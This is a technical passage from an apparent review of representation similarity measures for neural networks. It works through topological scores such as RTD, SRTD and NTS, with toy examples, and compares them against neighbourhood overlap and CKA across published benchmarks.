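Missed duplicates could also produce matches at this scale. Koepke and colleagues say most of the matches in their examples from the largest galleries are near-copies they failed to remove. But a near-copy of a query would usually be its nearest neighbour in both models, and the overlap of 0.001 at k = 1 means the models agree on the nearest neighbour for only about one query out of 1,024. At k = 10, the models share about 80 neighbours across all queries, so near-copies of the queries probably explain only a few of them.

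Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that overlap remains far above chance, and put it at about 800 times chance for 15 million samples. That ratio fits the chance level for a gallery of one million. For 15 million, chance is 10/15,000,000, so an overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. Their objection to such multiples, described earlier, still applies, because an overlap of about 1% is far from convergence. The low overlap is a good argument against the claim that vision and language models already share one representation, but it doesn't show that they share only categories.

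Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the local interpretation but added another measure when they studied how language models represent sentences and their translations. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, they cite as a drawback that overlap depends on sample size, and they also use information imbalance, which gave consistent results. Information imbalance is less sensitive to gallery size because it divides the average neighbour rank by the number of points. In the example with random errors, it stays below 0.01 for both 1,000 and a million points. Because of this division, a low value does not show that two models share their closest neighbours in a dense gallery.

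You et al. argue that models also share global relations, but their results may depend on sample size too. Most of the links shared across their spanning trees are between nearest neighbours, and these links become shorter as the gallery grows.

Proponents of the two hypotheses have said little about the larger galleries. Gröger and colleagues do not discuss them in the main text of the conference version of their paper. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, who helped propose the Platonic hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements, but do not describe his arguments. The original paper had already acknowledged that agreement would be limited when images and text do not contain the same information, but did not say how much this would matter.

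Shi and colleagues suggest measuring how overlap changes with model size at several values of k/n. A trend that continued at small fractions would be evidence that stronger models increasingly agree about close neighbours. If the trend appeared only near 1%, Koepke and colleagues' interpretation would be more convincing. The test would need many more than 1,024 queries, because very few neighbours match at the smallest fractions.

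## How topological measures compare two representations

Neighbourhood size, kernel width and gallery size all set the scale at which a score compares two representations. Topological measures don't require choosing a scale, because they use every distance threshold. As the threshold rises, they track which points join into clusters and which surround a hole. On the nine items, they can detect both the change from A to B and the one from A to C, but their scores still give more weight to some distances than to others.

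### From a threshold to a barcode

Two points are linked if the distance between them is no greater than a chosen threshold. When three points are all linked to one another, the triangle between them is filled in, and larger groups are treated the same way. At a threshold of zero, every point is separate. As the threshold rises, points join into clusters, and clusters merge until everything is connected.

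Links can also form a loop around an empty space. If twelve points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so they link into a ring when the threshold reaches that distance. The hole stays open until the threshold reaches 1.73, when filled triangles cover it. Points on a sphere can surround a hollow space, called a void.

Persistent homology records the thresholds at which each cluster, loop and void appears and disappears. Each of these features becomes a bar between its two thresholds, and the full list of bars is the barcode. The loop in the ring is a bar from 0.52 to 1.73. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) explains that a long bar suggests a real hole in the shape the points came from. Short bars often come from accidental gaps between points.

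Every cluster bar starts at zero, because each point begins as its own cluster, and one bar ends whenever two clusters merge. The merge distances are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree. In A, items a and b of each cluster merge at 1, and c joins them at 2. Clusters 1 and 2 merge at 7, the distance from c1 to a2, and cluster 3 joins them at 27. Eight bars therefore end, at 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 7 and 27, and the ninth never ends. A has no loops because its items lie on a line.

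B and C have exactly the same barcode, because they occupy the same nine positions as A.

### Measures that ignore which point is which

The Geometry Score ignores the item labels, so it can't distinguish A, B and C. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, designed it to test whether artificial images are as varied as the real ones they imitate. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the points, called landmarks, and use all the points to decide which landmarks to link.
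2. Raise the threshold, and record for what share of its range there are no loops, exactly one loop, exactly two, and so on.
3. Repeat with many random sets of landmarks and average the shares.
4. Add up the squared differences between the two sets' average shares.

The averaging is necessary because the loops depend on the landmarks. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) notes that the number of landmarks must also stay fixed.

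Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, proposed a related measure, the intrinsic multi-scale distance (IMD), which doesn't use barcodes. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, five by default, and calculates how heat would spread along the links. For a spreading time t, it summarises the result as

h(t) = Σ exp(−λᵢt)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Short times reflect small neighbourhoods, while at very long times h(t) approaches the number of disconnected pieces. IMD is the largest value, over all t, of

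exp(−2(t + 1/t)) × |h(t) in one representation − h(t) in the other|

The first factor peaks at t = 1 and is almost zero outside 0.1 to 10. IMD therefore mostly compares medium scales, and Tsitsulin and colleagues acknowledge that it is insensitive to local changes.

Ignoring the labels is useful when there is no pairing between the points. For example, Tsitsulin and colleagues compared word vectors from Wikipedias in different languages without matching the words. When two networks process the same inputs, the pairing is known, and ignoring it discards information about which inputs each network places together.

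### Representation topology divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Topology Divergence*, designed RTD to use both the barcode and the pairing. The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of 500 inputs and compute their distance matrix in each representation.
2. Divide each matrix by its own 0.9 quantile, the distance that 90% of the pairs do not exceed.
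3. For every pair, take the smaller of the two distances. At any threshold, the resulting combined graph links two points if they are close in at least one representation.
4. Build a larger graph whose loops correspond to differences between the combined graph and the first representation.
5. Compute the barcode of those loops and add up the lengths of its bars.
6. Average the total over ten random samples, then swap the two representations, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

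The combined graph contains every link in the first representation and any that the second adds, so its clusters merge at the same threshold as in the first representation or at a lower one. If two clusters merge at threshold 1 in the combined graph and at threshold 2 in the first representation, RTD records a bar from 1 to 2. It also records loops that exist in the combined graph but not yet in the first representation.

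The larger graph in step 4 turns both kinds of difference into loops. It contains each point i, its copy i′, and one extra point O. Distances between the original points come from the first representation, and distances between the copies come from the combined graph. Each original point is at distance zero from its copy and from O, and O is never linked to a copy.

Suppose i and j are 2 apart in the first representation and 1 apart in the second. At a threshold of 1, i′ and j′ become linked, which creates a loop from O to i, i′, j′, j and back to O. At 2, i and j become linked, and the triangles this creates fill the loop. If another chain of links had already joined i and j in the first representation, the loop would fill earlier. This is why RTD can use the barcode for loops to measure differences in how the two representations cluster points.

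The nine items illustrate what the bars mean. Their distances are unscaled, but scaling would only divide every total by 40, because the 0.9 quantile of the distances is 40 in all three representations.

For A and B, the combined graph joins all three members of each cluster at a threshold of 1, because A links a to b and B links a to c. In A alone, c joins only at 2. Each cluster therefore contributes a bar from 1 to 2, and RTD is 3.

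For A and C, the combined graph joins all three clusters at 7, because A links cluster 1 to cluster 2 and C links cluster 1 to cluster 3. In A alone, cluster 3 joins only at 27. This gives one bar from 7 to 27, so RTD is 20. The bars show that A and B differ in how they arrange nearby items, while A and C differ in how they arrange whole clusters.

The two directions give the same result in these examples, but they can differ greatly. If the second representation placed every input at the same point, the combined graph would join all the inputs at distance zero. Without scaling, RTD from A to that representation would be 43, the total length of A's cluster bars, but RTD in the other direction would be zero. The average, 21.5, would not show which representation had lost its structure.

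### What a score of zero guarantees

Barannikov and colleagues prove that if their barcode is empty in both directions, for loops and every higher dimension, then the two representations have identical ordinary barcodes. The representations' clusters, loops and voids also match in location, so the same points cluster together at every threshold.

The standard score uses only the loops of the larger graph, so a score of zero guarantees less. If it is zero in both directions, the clusters in the sample match at every threshold, and every loop in the combined graph is also in both representations. But a loop may fill in earlier in the combined graph than in one of the representations, and only the higher-dimensional bars would show that.

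Points can change nearest neighbours even when the barcode is empty in every dimension. Suppose one representation places points a, b and c at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the other swaps a and b. In both, a and b merge at distance 1 and c joins them at distance 2, so RTD is zero in every dimension, with or without scaling, but the nearest neighbour of c changes from b to a. Klabunde and colleagues describe representations with an RTD of zero as equivalent, which is true only in that their clusters and holes match.

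### RTD-lite keeps only the clusters

Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, simplified RTD by leaving out the loops in the combined graph. They match each merger in the combined graph with one in the first representation, which gives n − 1 bars, some of length zero. The sum of the bar lengths is then the difference between the total lengths of two minimum spanning trees:

RTD-lite = T(first representation) − T(combined graph)

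The tree for A has a total length of 43. The tree for the combined graph has a length of 40 for A and B, and 23 for A and C, so RTD-lite is 3 for the first pair and 20 for the second. Full RTD is the same for both pairs because these combined graphs have no loops.

RTD-lite and full RTD differ when a loop opens or closes. Suppose one representation places twelve inputs around the ring described earlier, and the other places them in a straight row with the same spacing. The trees for the ring, the row and the combined graph all consist of eleven links of length 0.52, so RTD-lite is zero in both directions. Without scaling, the ring's loop appears in full RTD as a bar of length 1.21 in one direction, and the other direction gives zero, so the average is 0.61.

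### Symmetric divergence

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, developed a version that needs only one direction. They also use a stricter graph, which takes the larger of the two distances for each pair and so links two points only if they are close in both representations. An earlier variant, Max-RTD, compares this strict graph with one representation. Symmetric RTD (SRTD) compares the strict graph directly with the combined graph. The simplified versions are again differences in tree length:

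Max-RTD-lite = T(strict graph) − T(first representation)

SRTD-lite = T(strict graph) − T(combined graph)

For A and B, the strict graph's tree has length 53, so SRTD-lite is 53 − 40 = 13. Of this, 9 comes from links within clusters and 4 from the gaps between them. For A and C, SRTD-lite is 76 − 23 = 53, all from the gaps between clusters.

The formulas also imply that SRTD-lite equals RTD-lite plus Max-RTD-lite, so it is larger than either when both are positive. For A and B, RTD-lite is 3, Max-RTD-lite is 10 and SRTD-lite is 13. Wang and Hu state that SRTD-lite always lies between the other two scores, but their proof shows this only for half of SRTD-lite, here 6.5, with the other two scores each averaged over both directions. For the full versions, they prove that SRTD is at most the sum of RTD and Max-RTD.

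### Normalised topological similarity

Wang and Hu also proposed normalised topological similarity (NTS), which compares rank order instead of the distances themselves. It computes a rank correlation across all pairs of points linked in at least one of the two minimum spanning trees. One version, NTS-E, correlates the pairs' distances in the two representations. The other, NTS-M, correlates the thresholds at which the two points of each pair first belong to the same cluster.

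NTS ranges from −1 to 1 and does not need the 0.9 quantile, since rescaling all distances leaves their ranks unchanged. NTS-M is less sensitive than NTS-E. When a and b swap places in the three-point example, NTS-M stays at 1 because the clusters merge in the same order, but NTS-E falls to 0.5.

The following table gives the unscaled scores for the nine items:

| Measure | A against B | A against C |
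|---|---|---|
| RTD and RTD-lite | 3 | 20 |
| Max-RTD-lite | 10 | 33 |
| SRTD-lite | 13 | 53 |
| NTS-E (higher means more similar) | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| NTS-M (higher means more similar) | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The measures that add up bar lengths score B as more similar to A than C is, while both versions of NTS score C as more similar. For A and C, six of the ten pairs that NTS uses are within clusters, where nothing has changed, and using ranks limits the effect of the other four. The measure from You et al., which counts the links that two trees share, also scores C as more similar, because A shares six of its eight links with C and only three with B. Topological measures can therefore emphasise either near or far relations, depending on how they turn a tree or barcode into a number.

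Two unrelated representations tend to score below zero on NTS-E, so a score of zero does not indicate chance-level agreement. Suppose their trees have no links in common. Half the pairs then come from the first tree, so they are close in the first representation but usually much further apart in the second. The other half have the opposite pattern. If the tree links are all shorter than the distances between unlinked pairs, the expected rank correlation is about −0.75. NTS-M should have a similar negative bias. Re-pairing the points at random, as Gröger and colleagues do for other measures, would give the chance level for a particular pair of networks.

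Wang and Hu also found that NTS scores for language models were unexpectedly low unless they first standardised the vectors. Standardising depends on the choice of axes, so NTS can then change when one representation rotates.

### How bar lengths depend on scale

RTD adds up bar lengths, which favours large distances less than squaring does. RTD is about seven times as large from A to C as from A to B, while the sum of squared distance changes, which determines RSA with ordinary correlation, is 97 times as large. But the imbalance in RTD still grows with the separation between clusters. If the clusters in A started at 0, 100 and 400, RTD would remain 3 for the change within clusters and rise to 200 for the change between them.

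Small distances may matter more in real representations because there are many of them. With 500 inputs in ten well-separated clusters, the spanning tree has 490 links within clusters and nine between them. Distances in high-dimensional spaces are also often similar, so a link within a cluster may be almost as long as one between clusters. RTD could then depend mostly on small disagreements among nearby points.

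Dividing by the 0.9 quantile adds another dependence on the broad layout. Moving cluster 3 in A from 40 to 400 changes no neighbour list, but it raises the 0.9 quantile from 40 to 400, so all scaled distances within clusters shrink to a tenth of their former size. RTD-lite from the original to the altered version is 0.36, all of it from links whose unscaled lengths have not changed. Scaled RTD-lite between A and B is only 0.075, even though they have no nearest neighbours in common.

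### Sample size and missing neighbours

RTD has no upper limit, and it tends to rise with the number of inputs because each additional input adds a link to the tree. If the data vary smoothly along 15 dimensions, increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 shortens the links by about 14% but gives the tree ten times as many. The total length of the tree therefore grows about 8.6-fold, and differences between trees will usually grow too. Raw scores are comparable only when the samples are the same size.

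Keeping the sample at 500 makes scores comparable but removes most close neighbours. In a random sample of 500 from 10,000 inputs, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about its twentieth nearest in the full set. With 15 million inputs, the size of Koepke and colleagues' largest gallery, it would be roughly the 30,000th. Averaging over ten samples makes the score more precise, but every sample is equally sparse, so the average doesn't account for the missing close neighbours.

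The sample can also miss the relations within categories. In a random sample of 500 images from 1,000 equally common categories, about 61% of the images will be the only one from their category. RTD on such a sample mostly compares how different categories are arranged, even though it uses every available threshold.

RTD-lite and NTS can use larger samples, but their results may still depend on how dense the sample is, for the same reason as the spanning-tree measure from You and colleagues. NTS measures agreement at a different scale with 500 inputs than with 50,000, although Wang and Hu present it as consistent across sample sizes because it is bounded. The fixed range makes scores easier to read but doesn't remove this difference in scale.

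### A few very long bars

A sum of bar lengths can also depend heavily on a few inputs. Wang and Hu compared the sixth layers of two language models on 1,000 examples from StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes, and found that a single bar dominated the total. This limits RTD-lite and SRTD-lite as measures of overall similarity, much as a few dominant images limit CKA.

Not every comparison has this problem. Wang and Hu also list the three longest bars for a DeepSeek model and the Qwen model it came from, using 1,000 questions and answers from TruthfulQA. The bars have lengths of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.56 out of a total of 80, so together they contribute only about 2% of the score, and the rest comes from many small disagreements.

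Long bars can still help identify inputs that two models treat differently, which a single similarity score cannot do. The longest bar in the DeepSeek comparison involved two questions about which relatives a person may not marry, one for Canada and one for the UK, both with the answer "Parents or grandparents". One model placed them much closer together than the other did, relative to its other distances.

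### The cost of finding loops

RTD takes a lot of computation because it must track triangles as well as pairs of points. A sample of 500 inputs produces a graph with 1,001 points, which can form up to 167 million triangles. In the worst case, computing time grows with the cube of the number of links, triangles and other pieces. Barannikov and colleagues note that the computation is usually much faster in practice, but Wang and Hu report that RTD with 1,000 inputs would have taken several days in their comparison of layers across ten small networks.

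Finding minimum spanning trees takes much less time and memory, both of which grow roughly with the square of the number of inputs. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared two representations of 50,000 images in 3.75 minutes with RTD-lite, while full RTD ran out of memory. They report 36 minutes for CKA, but linear CKA can be much faster when the layers have far fewer neurons than inputs, because it doesn't require a matrix of similarities between every pair of inputs.

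### Noise in many dimensions

Barcodes are stable, meaning that moving every point slightly changes the bars only slightly. But small errors in many coordinates can add up to a large movement of the point. Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space. They added random noise to every coordinate and checked whether one loop still had a clearly longer bar than the others.

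Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate adds 2 × 50 × 0.25², or 6.25, to a typical squared distance. Two points that would otherwise coincide are about 2.5 apart, while points on opposite sides of the circle are about 3.2 apart instead of 2. Random variation of about 0.25 in each distance makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. Damrich and colleagues could no longer detect the loop from ordinary distances once the standard deviation reached about 0.2.

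Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, proved that this problem persists as the number of dimensions increases if the number of points stays fixed. The error in the cluster barcode grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and the loop barcode does not approach the correct one.

A trained network usually gives the same vector each time for the same input, so its representation has no measurement noise of this kind. But small, unrelated differences between two networks across thousands of coordinates could have a similar effect. This effect should be weaker if most of the variation lies along a few directions. As with neighbourhood overlap, noise does not average out in RTD, because every bar has positive length.

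Hiraoka and colleagues suggest first reducing the number of dimensions with a version of principal component analysis. They prove that this limits the error but does not remove it, and the method requires knowing how many dimensions the underlying shape has.

Damrich and colleagues had more success by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and basing the distances on random walks along those links. Two points count as close if many short paths connect them, so one misplaced link has little effect. These distances revealed the circle at noise levels where ordinary distances failed. RTD could use them too, because it accepts any table of distances. But someone would then have to choose how many neighbours to link, and using every threshold was meant to avoid choosing a neighbourhood size.

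## What direct comparisons of the measures show

RTD and its relatives use distances at every threshold, so they could in principle detect changes that neighbourhood overlap and CKA both miss. The experiments in the papers that introduced them can't show whether they do, because none includes neighbourhood overlap. Barannikov and colleagues mostly compared RTD with CKA, and Wang and Hu compared SRTD and NTS with CKA and RSA. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) included overlap in *ReSi*, a much broader benchmark of 24 measures, and found that no measure was best throughout.

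| Test | Measures compared | What counted as right | Overlap included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters and rings | RTD, CKA, IMD and others | Similarity falls as the number of clusters or rings moves away from the original | No |
| Changes to image classifiers | RTD, CKA | Scores follow disagreement between predictions | No |
| Layers of ten small networks | NTS, RTD family, CKA, RSA | Nearby layers are more similar | No |
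| 17 language models | NTS, RTD family, CKA | Related models are more similar | No |
| ReSi | 24 measures | Six separate tests | Yes |
| Reasoning-tuned models | CKA, overlap | No fixed answer | Yes, but no topological measure |

### One cloud split into clusters

Barannikov and colleagues drew 300 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian. They split the points into 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 or 12 clusters, spaced the clusters around a circle of radius 10, and compared each version with the original cloud. Under a good measure, similarity should fall as the number of clusters rises. In a second test, they arranged 500 points on five concentric rings and compared this arrangement with versions that had five, four, three, two and one rings.

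Each measure was scored by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The other measures included SVCCA, which finds the directions in two representations that correlate best, and a topological loss that Michael Moor and colleagues designed for training autoencoders.

| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
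| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median distance | 0.23, 0.04, 0.14 | – |
| Topological autoencoder loss | −0.52 | – |

RTD correctly ordered all 21 pairs of the seven split versions, and linear CKA correctly ordered 13. On the rings, IMD did as well as RTD, although it doesn't use the correspondence between points. One of the five ring comparisons compares the five rings with themselves, which gives CKA its maximum of 1. CKA's correlation of −0.2 therefore means that it ordered the other four exactly backwards. The topological autoencoder loss did worst on the clusters, so using topology doesn't guarantee a good result.

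CKA's poor ranking on the clusters is consistent with it having detected the split. If points join clusters regardless of where they started, CKA between the original cloud and any version with three or more clusters should be about 0.03. It then has almost no room to fall as the number of clusters grows, so chance variation decides the order.

Neighbourhood overlap would probably have matched RTD's perfect score. Each cluster moves as a block, so a point keeps those of its ten nearest neighbours that end up in its own cluster and loses the others. With random assignment to c equal clusters, the expected overlap at k = 10 is the share of the other 299 points that are in the same cluster:

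overlap = (300/c − 1) / 299

| Clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected overlap | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The cluster test therefore shows that RTD detects something CKA misses, but a simple local measure should detect it too.

### Why RTD-lite ranked the clusters backwards

Wang and Hu repeated the cluster test with more measures. SRTD, SRTD-lite and NTS tracked the number of clusters, while CKA and RSA did not. RTD-lite incorrectly indicated more similarity as the number of clusters rose. Wang and Hu conclude that a robust measure needs the stricter graph that SRTD uses.

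Another possible explanation is the scaling by the 0.9 quantile. This quantile is about 3 for the single cloud and about 20 for the split versions, so scaled distances within a cluster are about one-seventh as long as the same distances in the single cloud. These differences add up over hundreds of short links and outweigh the gaps between clusters. They shrink as the number of clusters rises, because a cluster of 25 points is sparser than one of 150 and so has longer links.

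Wang and Hu's figures fit this explanation. The difference between the two directions of RTD falls from 13.1 with two clusters to 7.7 with twelve. Without scaling, RTD-lite should rank the versions correctly, because the split doesn't change distances within clusters and lengthens nearly all the others. Full RTD also counts loops, which may be why it passed the original test.

### Maps of handwritten digits

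Both papers also compared two-dimensional UMAP maps of handwritten digits. The maps differed in how many neighbours UMAP considered for each point, from 10 to 200. Maps made with similar settings were expected to be more alike.

RTD, SRTD-lite and NTS all changed steadily with the number of neighbours used to make the map. But under CKA, the map made with 10 neighbours was closer to the one made with 200 than to the one made with 20. Wang and Hu found that RSA behaved much like CKA.

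This result may reflect the behaviour of UMAP more than that of CKA. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, and it constrains the positions of whole clusters much less. If two maps place the same clusters differently, a low CKA correctly indicates a difference in the broad layout. Neighbourhood overlap would have been the natural measure to compare with CKA here, because the setting directly controls the size of the neighbourhoods that UMAP is designed to preserve.

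Wang and Hu also constructed two arrangements whose clusters merge in the same order but lie in different places. The NTS between them is 1, but the CKA is only about 0.68, because NTS by design ignores some of the differences that affect CKA.

### Disagreement between predictions

RTD's strongest result on trained networks concerns the networks' predictions. Barannikov and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and compared the representation after each round of training with the final one. They also measured disagreement, the share of images that two versions of a network classify differently, and divided it by the average error rate.

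RTD had a correlation with disagreement of 0.98 for VGG-11 and 0.97 for ResNet-20, while 1 − CKA had correlations of 0.82 and 0.92. Other tests used images distorted in eight ways, such as by blurring or rotation, and a network trained on one image collection and then retrained on another. RTD followed disagreement more closely than CKA did in all 12 comparisons, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for CKA.

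In results that Barannikov and colleagues report in an appendix, CKA usually followed the error rate more closely than RTD did, with the higher correlation in nine of ten comparisons. For blurred images, for example, the correlation with the error rate was 0.999 for CKA and 0.96 for RTD. Which measure looks closer to the network's behaviour therefore depends on which behaviour is used for the comparison.

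All these correlations are high partly because everything in the experiments moves in one direction. As blur increases, representations and predictions both change more, so any measure that rises steadily will correlate with disagreement. The gap between 0.98 and 0.91 reflects the shapes of the two curves. A harder test would compare networks at the same stage of training, where no common trend links the scores.

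One such comparison used two groups of four ResNet-20 networks, one from separate training runs and the other from a quicker method that produces less varied networks. In the second group, disagreement was 34% lower, RTD was 32% lower and 1 − CKA was 65% lower. Barannikov and colleagues take the similar drops in disagreement and RTD as evidence for RTD, but the size of a percentage drop depends on how a measure is expressed. The square root of 1 − CKA, which behaves more like a distance, is only 41% lower.

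Another experiment added increasing noise to the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, and compared changes in its internal representations with a standard score of how much the images had changed. RTD's correlation with that score was 0.97, and CKA's was 0.79. This experiment again tests only one steady change and doesn't compare RTD with a local measure.

### Layers of ten small networks

Wang and Hu trained ten small eight-layer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and each reached an accuracy above 89%. They compared the layers of all 45 pairs of networks on 5,000 test images, but used only 500 for full RTD because it requires a lot of computation.

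With CKA, RSA and NTS, similarity fell as layers grew further apart. SRTD-lite did not follow this pattern and could put the eighth layer closer to the first than to the fourth. RTD and RTD-lite gave similarly irregular maps. Wang and Hu attribute this irregularity to the unbounded scores and the division by the 0.9 quantile. The irregularity is a serious weakness in RTD-type scores, since comparing layers is one of the most common uses of similarity measures.

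NTS and the RTD family did both show a sharp break at the final pooling layer, which CKA and RSA did not. Pooling does change what the representation contains, because it averages each of the network's 64 features over all positions in the image and so discards information about where things are.

Whether a similarity score should show a break there is a matter of judgement. Averaging over positions could easily change which images are nearest neighbours while leaving the broad categories in place. Neighbourhood overlap might then show the same break, and the contrast would be between local and global measures rather than specific to topology. Measuring overlap on the same layers would take little compute and would settle whether the contrast is specific to topology.

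### Seventeen language models

For language models, Wang and Hu used 1,000 questions and answers from each of two datasets, TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, and represented each text by the vector for its last token. They first compared the layers within each model. NTS produced similar patterns for models in the same family, for the Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama families. CKA did so only for the InternLM family, partly because many CKA scores were close to the maximum.

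They then compared 17 models with one another at the sixth layer, which they chose because it separated the models best. Outside the Llama family, most CKA scores were above 0.8, which made it hard to tell families apart. NTS scores were more spread out.

One comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a DeepSeek model distilled from it, meaning that developers trained the Qwen model further on a stronger model's answers. The two were surprisingly dissimilar by CKA but highly similar by NTS-E. Wang and Hu conclude that distillation changed the geometry but preserved the topological structure.

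Wang and Hu may not have computed the two measures on the same input. They describe standardising the vectors only for NTS. Standardising gives every coordinate equal variance, so it could prevent a few coordinates from dominating the others, which can distort CKA. A fair comparison would compute CKA on the standardised vectors as well.

SRTD-lite, a topological measure that sums bar lengths, gave a higher divergence for the distilled model and its parent (80) than for InternLM and Mistral models from different developers (47), making the unrelated pair appear more similar. Wang and Hu accept that sums of bar lengths are unreliable for tracing a model's origins and recommend NTS instead. The successful result therefore applies to one rank-based score on one standardised layer, not to topological measures in general.

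### Six tests in ReSi

Klabunde and colleagues built their benchmark from 14 network designs and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of the six tests ask whether similarity follows what networks predict:

- **Accuracy:** do networks with similar accuracy have similar representations?
- **Predictions:** do networks that make similar predictions have similar representations?

These tests use ten networks that differ only in their random seeds. Three others use groups of five networks, and a measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar:

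- **Random labels:** the groups differ in how many training labels are random.
- **Shortcuts:** they differ in how reliably an added clue, such as a coloured dot, gives away the answer.
- **Augmentation:** they differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training data.

The last test, **layer order**, asks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get further apart.

Klabunde and colleagues used the Jaccard version of overlap, with k = 10 and cosine similarity, and RTD with its standard settings. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard overlap was best for vision, and neighbour-based measures were also the strongest for graphs. RSA did not stand out. Topological measures generally did worse than those based on neighbours or on whole similarity matrices.

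RTD does better in the detailed results for graph networks. The table gives averages over ten combinations of network and dataset, or nine for augmentation. The rows for accuracy, predictions and layer order show rank correlations. The others show the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the groups are perfectly separated and about 0.29 for random scores with three groups of five.

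| Test, graph networks | Overlap | RSA | CKA | RTD | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Predictions (disagreement) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random labels | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Shortcuts | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Augmentation | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Layer order | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

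RTD has the highest average on two of the six tests. But its average correlation with disagreement is 0.05, far below the 0.91 or more that Barannikov and colleagues found. The networks in this test differ only by seed, so there is no steady trend along which RTD and disagreement both rise. The benchmark also uses other kinds of network, which may explain part of the drop.

Klabunde and colleagues also give examples from language and vision. Each cell below gives the number for BERT, a language model, on film reviews, followed by the number for ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs. In these examples, the test of predictions compares the probabilities that the networks assign to each category.

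| Test, BERT / ResNet-18 | Overlap | RSA | CKA | RTD | IMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.17 / −0.11 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.09 | −0.06 / 0.17 |
| Predictions | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.33 / −0.18 | 0.02 / −0.11 |
| Random labels | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.27 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.39 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.67 |
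| Augmentation | 0.39 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.56 |
| Layer order | 0.96 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.39 / 0.97 | 0.54 / 0.00 |

Overlap followed predictions best in both networks. RTD had a negative correlation for ResNet-18, the same broad type of network for which Barannikov and colleagues had reported strong results. On layer order, RTD did very well for ResNet-18 and badly for BERT, so the irregular layer maps that Wang and Hu found do not appear in every network. Overlap did well on layer order for BERT and badly for ResNet-18.

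Topological measures succeeded most clearly in the random-label test on Cora, a collection of scientific papers linked by citations. For three of the four network designs, IMD scored 0.73 to 0.97 and RTD scored 0.56 to 0.92. CKA, RSA and overlap all scored between 0.42 and 0.46.

The design of the test probably explains much of this, because each seed also produced a different set of random labels. Two networks that memorised different random labels are unlikely to place the same papers close together, so a measure that pairs the points should rate the networks as dissimilar, even though they belong to the same group. IMD does not use the pairing and can detect that both networks arranged their points in a similar overall shape. RTD uses the pairing, but its score also depends on how tightly each network packs its points.

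This information is useful, but it doesn't measure whether two networks organise the same inputs alike. Methods that don't use topology can also provide it. Second-order cosine similarity, which compares the cosine similarities between each point and its nearest neighbours, reached 0.56 to 0.73 on the same three designs.

The benchmark used only one neighbourhood size, and five of its six tests used only the last hidden layer. It also did not compare vision models with language models, so it can't show which measure is best for the dispute over convergence.

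### Local and global change in reasoning models

*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* used both CKA and overlap to study how two kinds of training change a language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it produces its own solutions and gets a reward when a program confirms the answer.

The study compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it, and that DeepSeek model with a version that had undergone long reinforcement learning. It repeated the comparisons after turning all three into embedding models, which produce one vector per text for tasks such as search. The points were individual tokens in long solutions to hard mathematics problems. The table gives Jaccard overlap, averaged over layers.

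| Pair | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| The same pair as embedding models | 0.069 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| Before and after reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |
| The same pair as embedding models | 0.451 | 0.474 | 0.531 |

Fine-tuning lowered both measures. Reinforcement learning left CKA high, but tokens kept only about 6.5 of their ten nearest neighbours (a Jaccard overlap of 0.484). The study presents its CKA results as heatmaps, without exact values to compare with the overlaps. It concludes that reinforcement learning preserves the global geometry and reorganises the local geometry.

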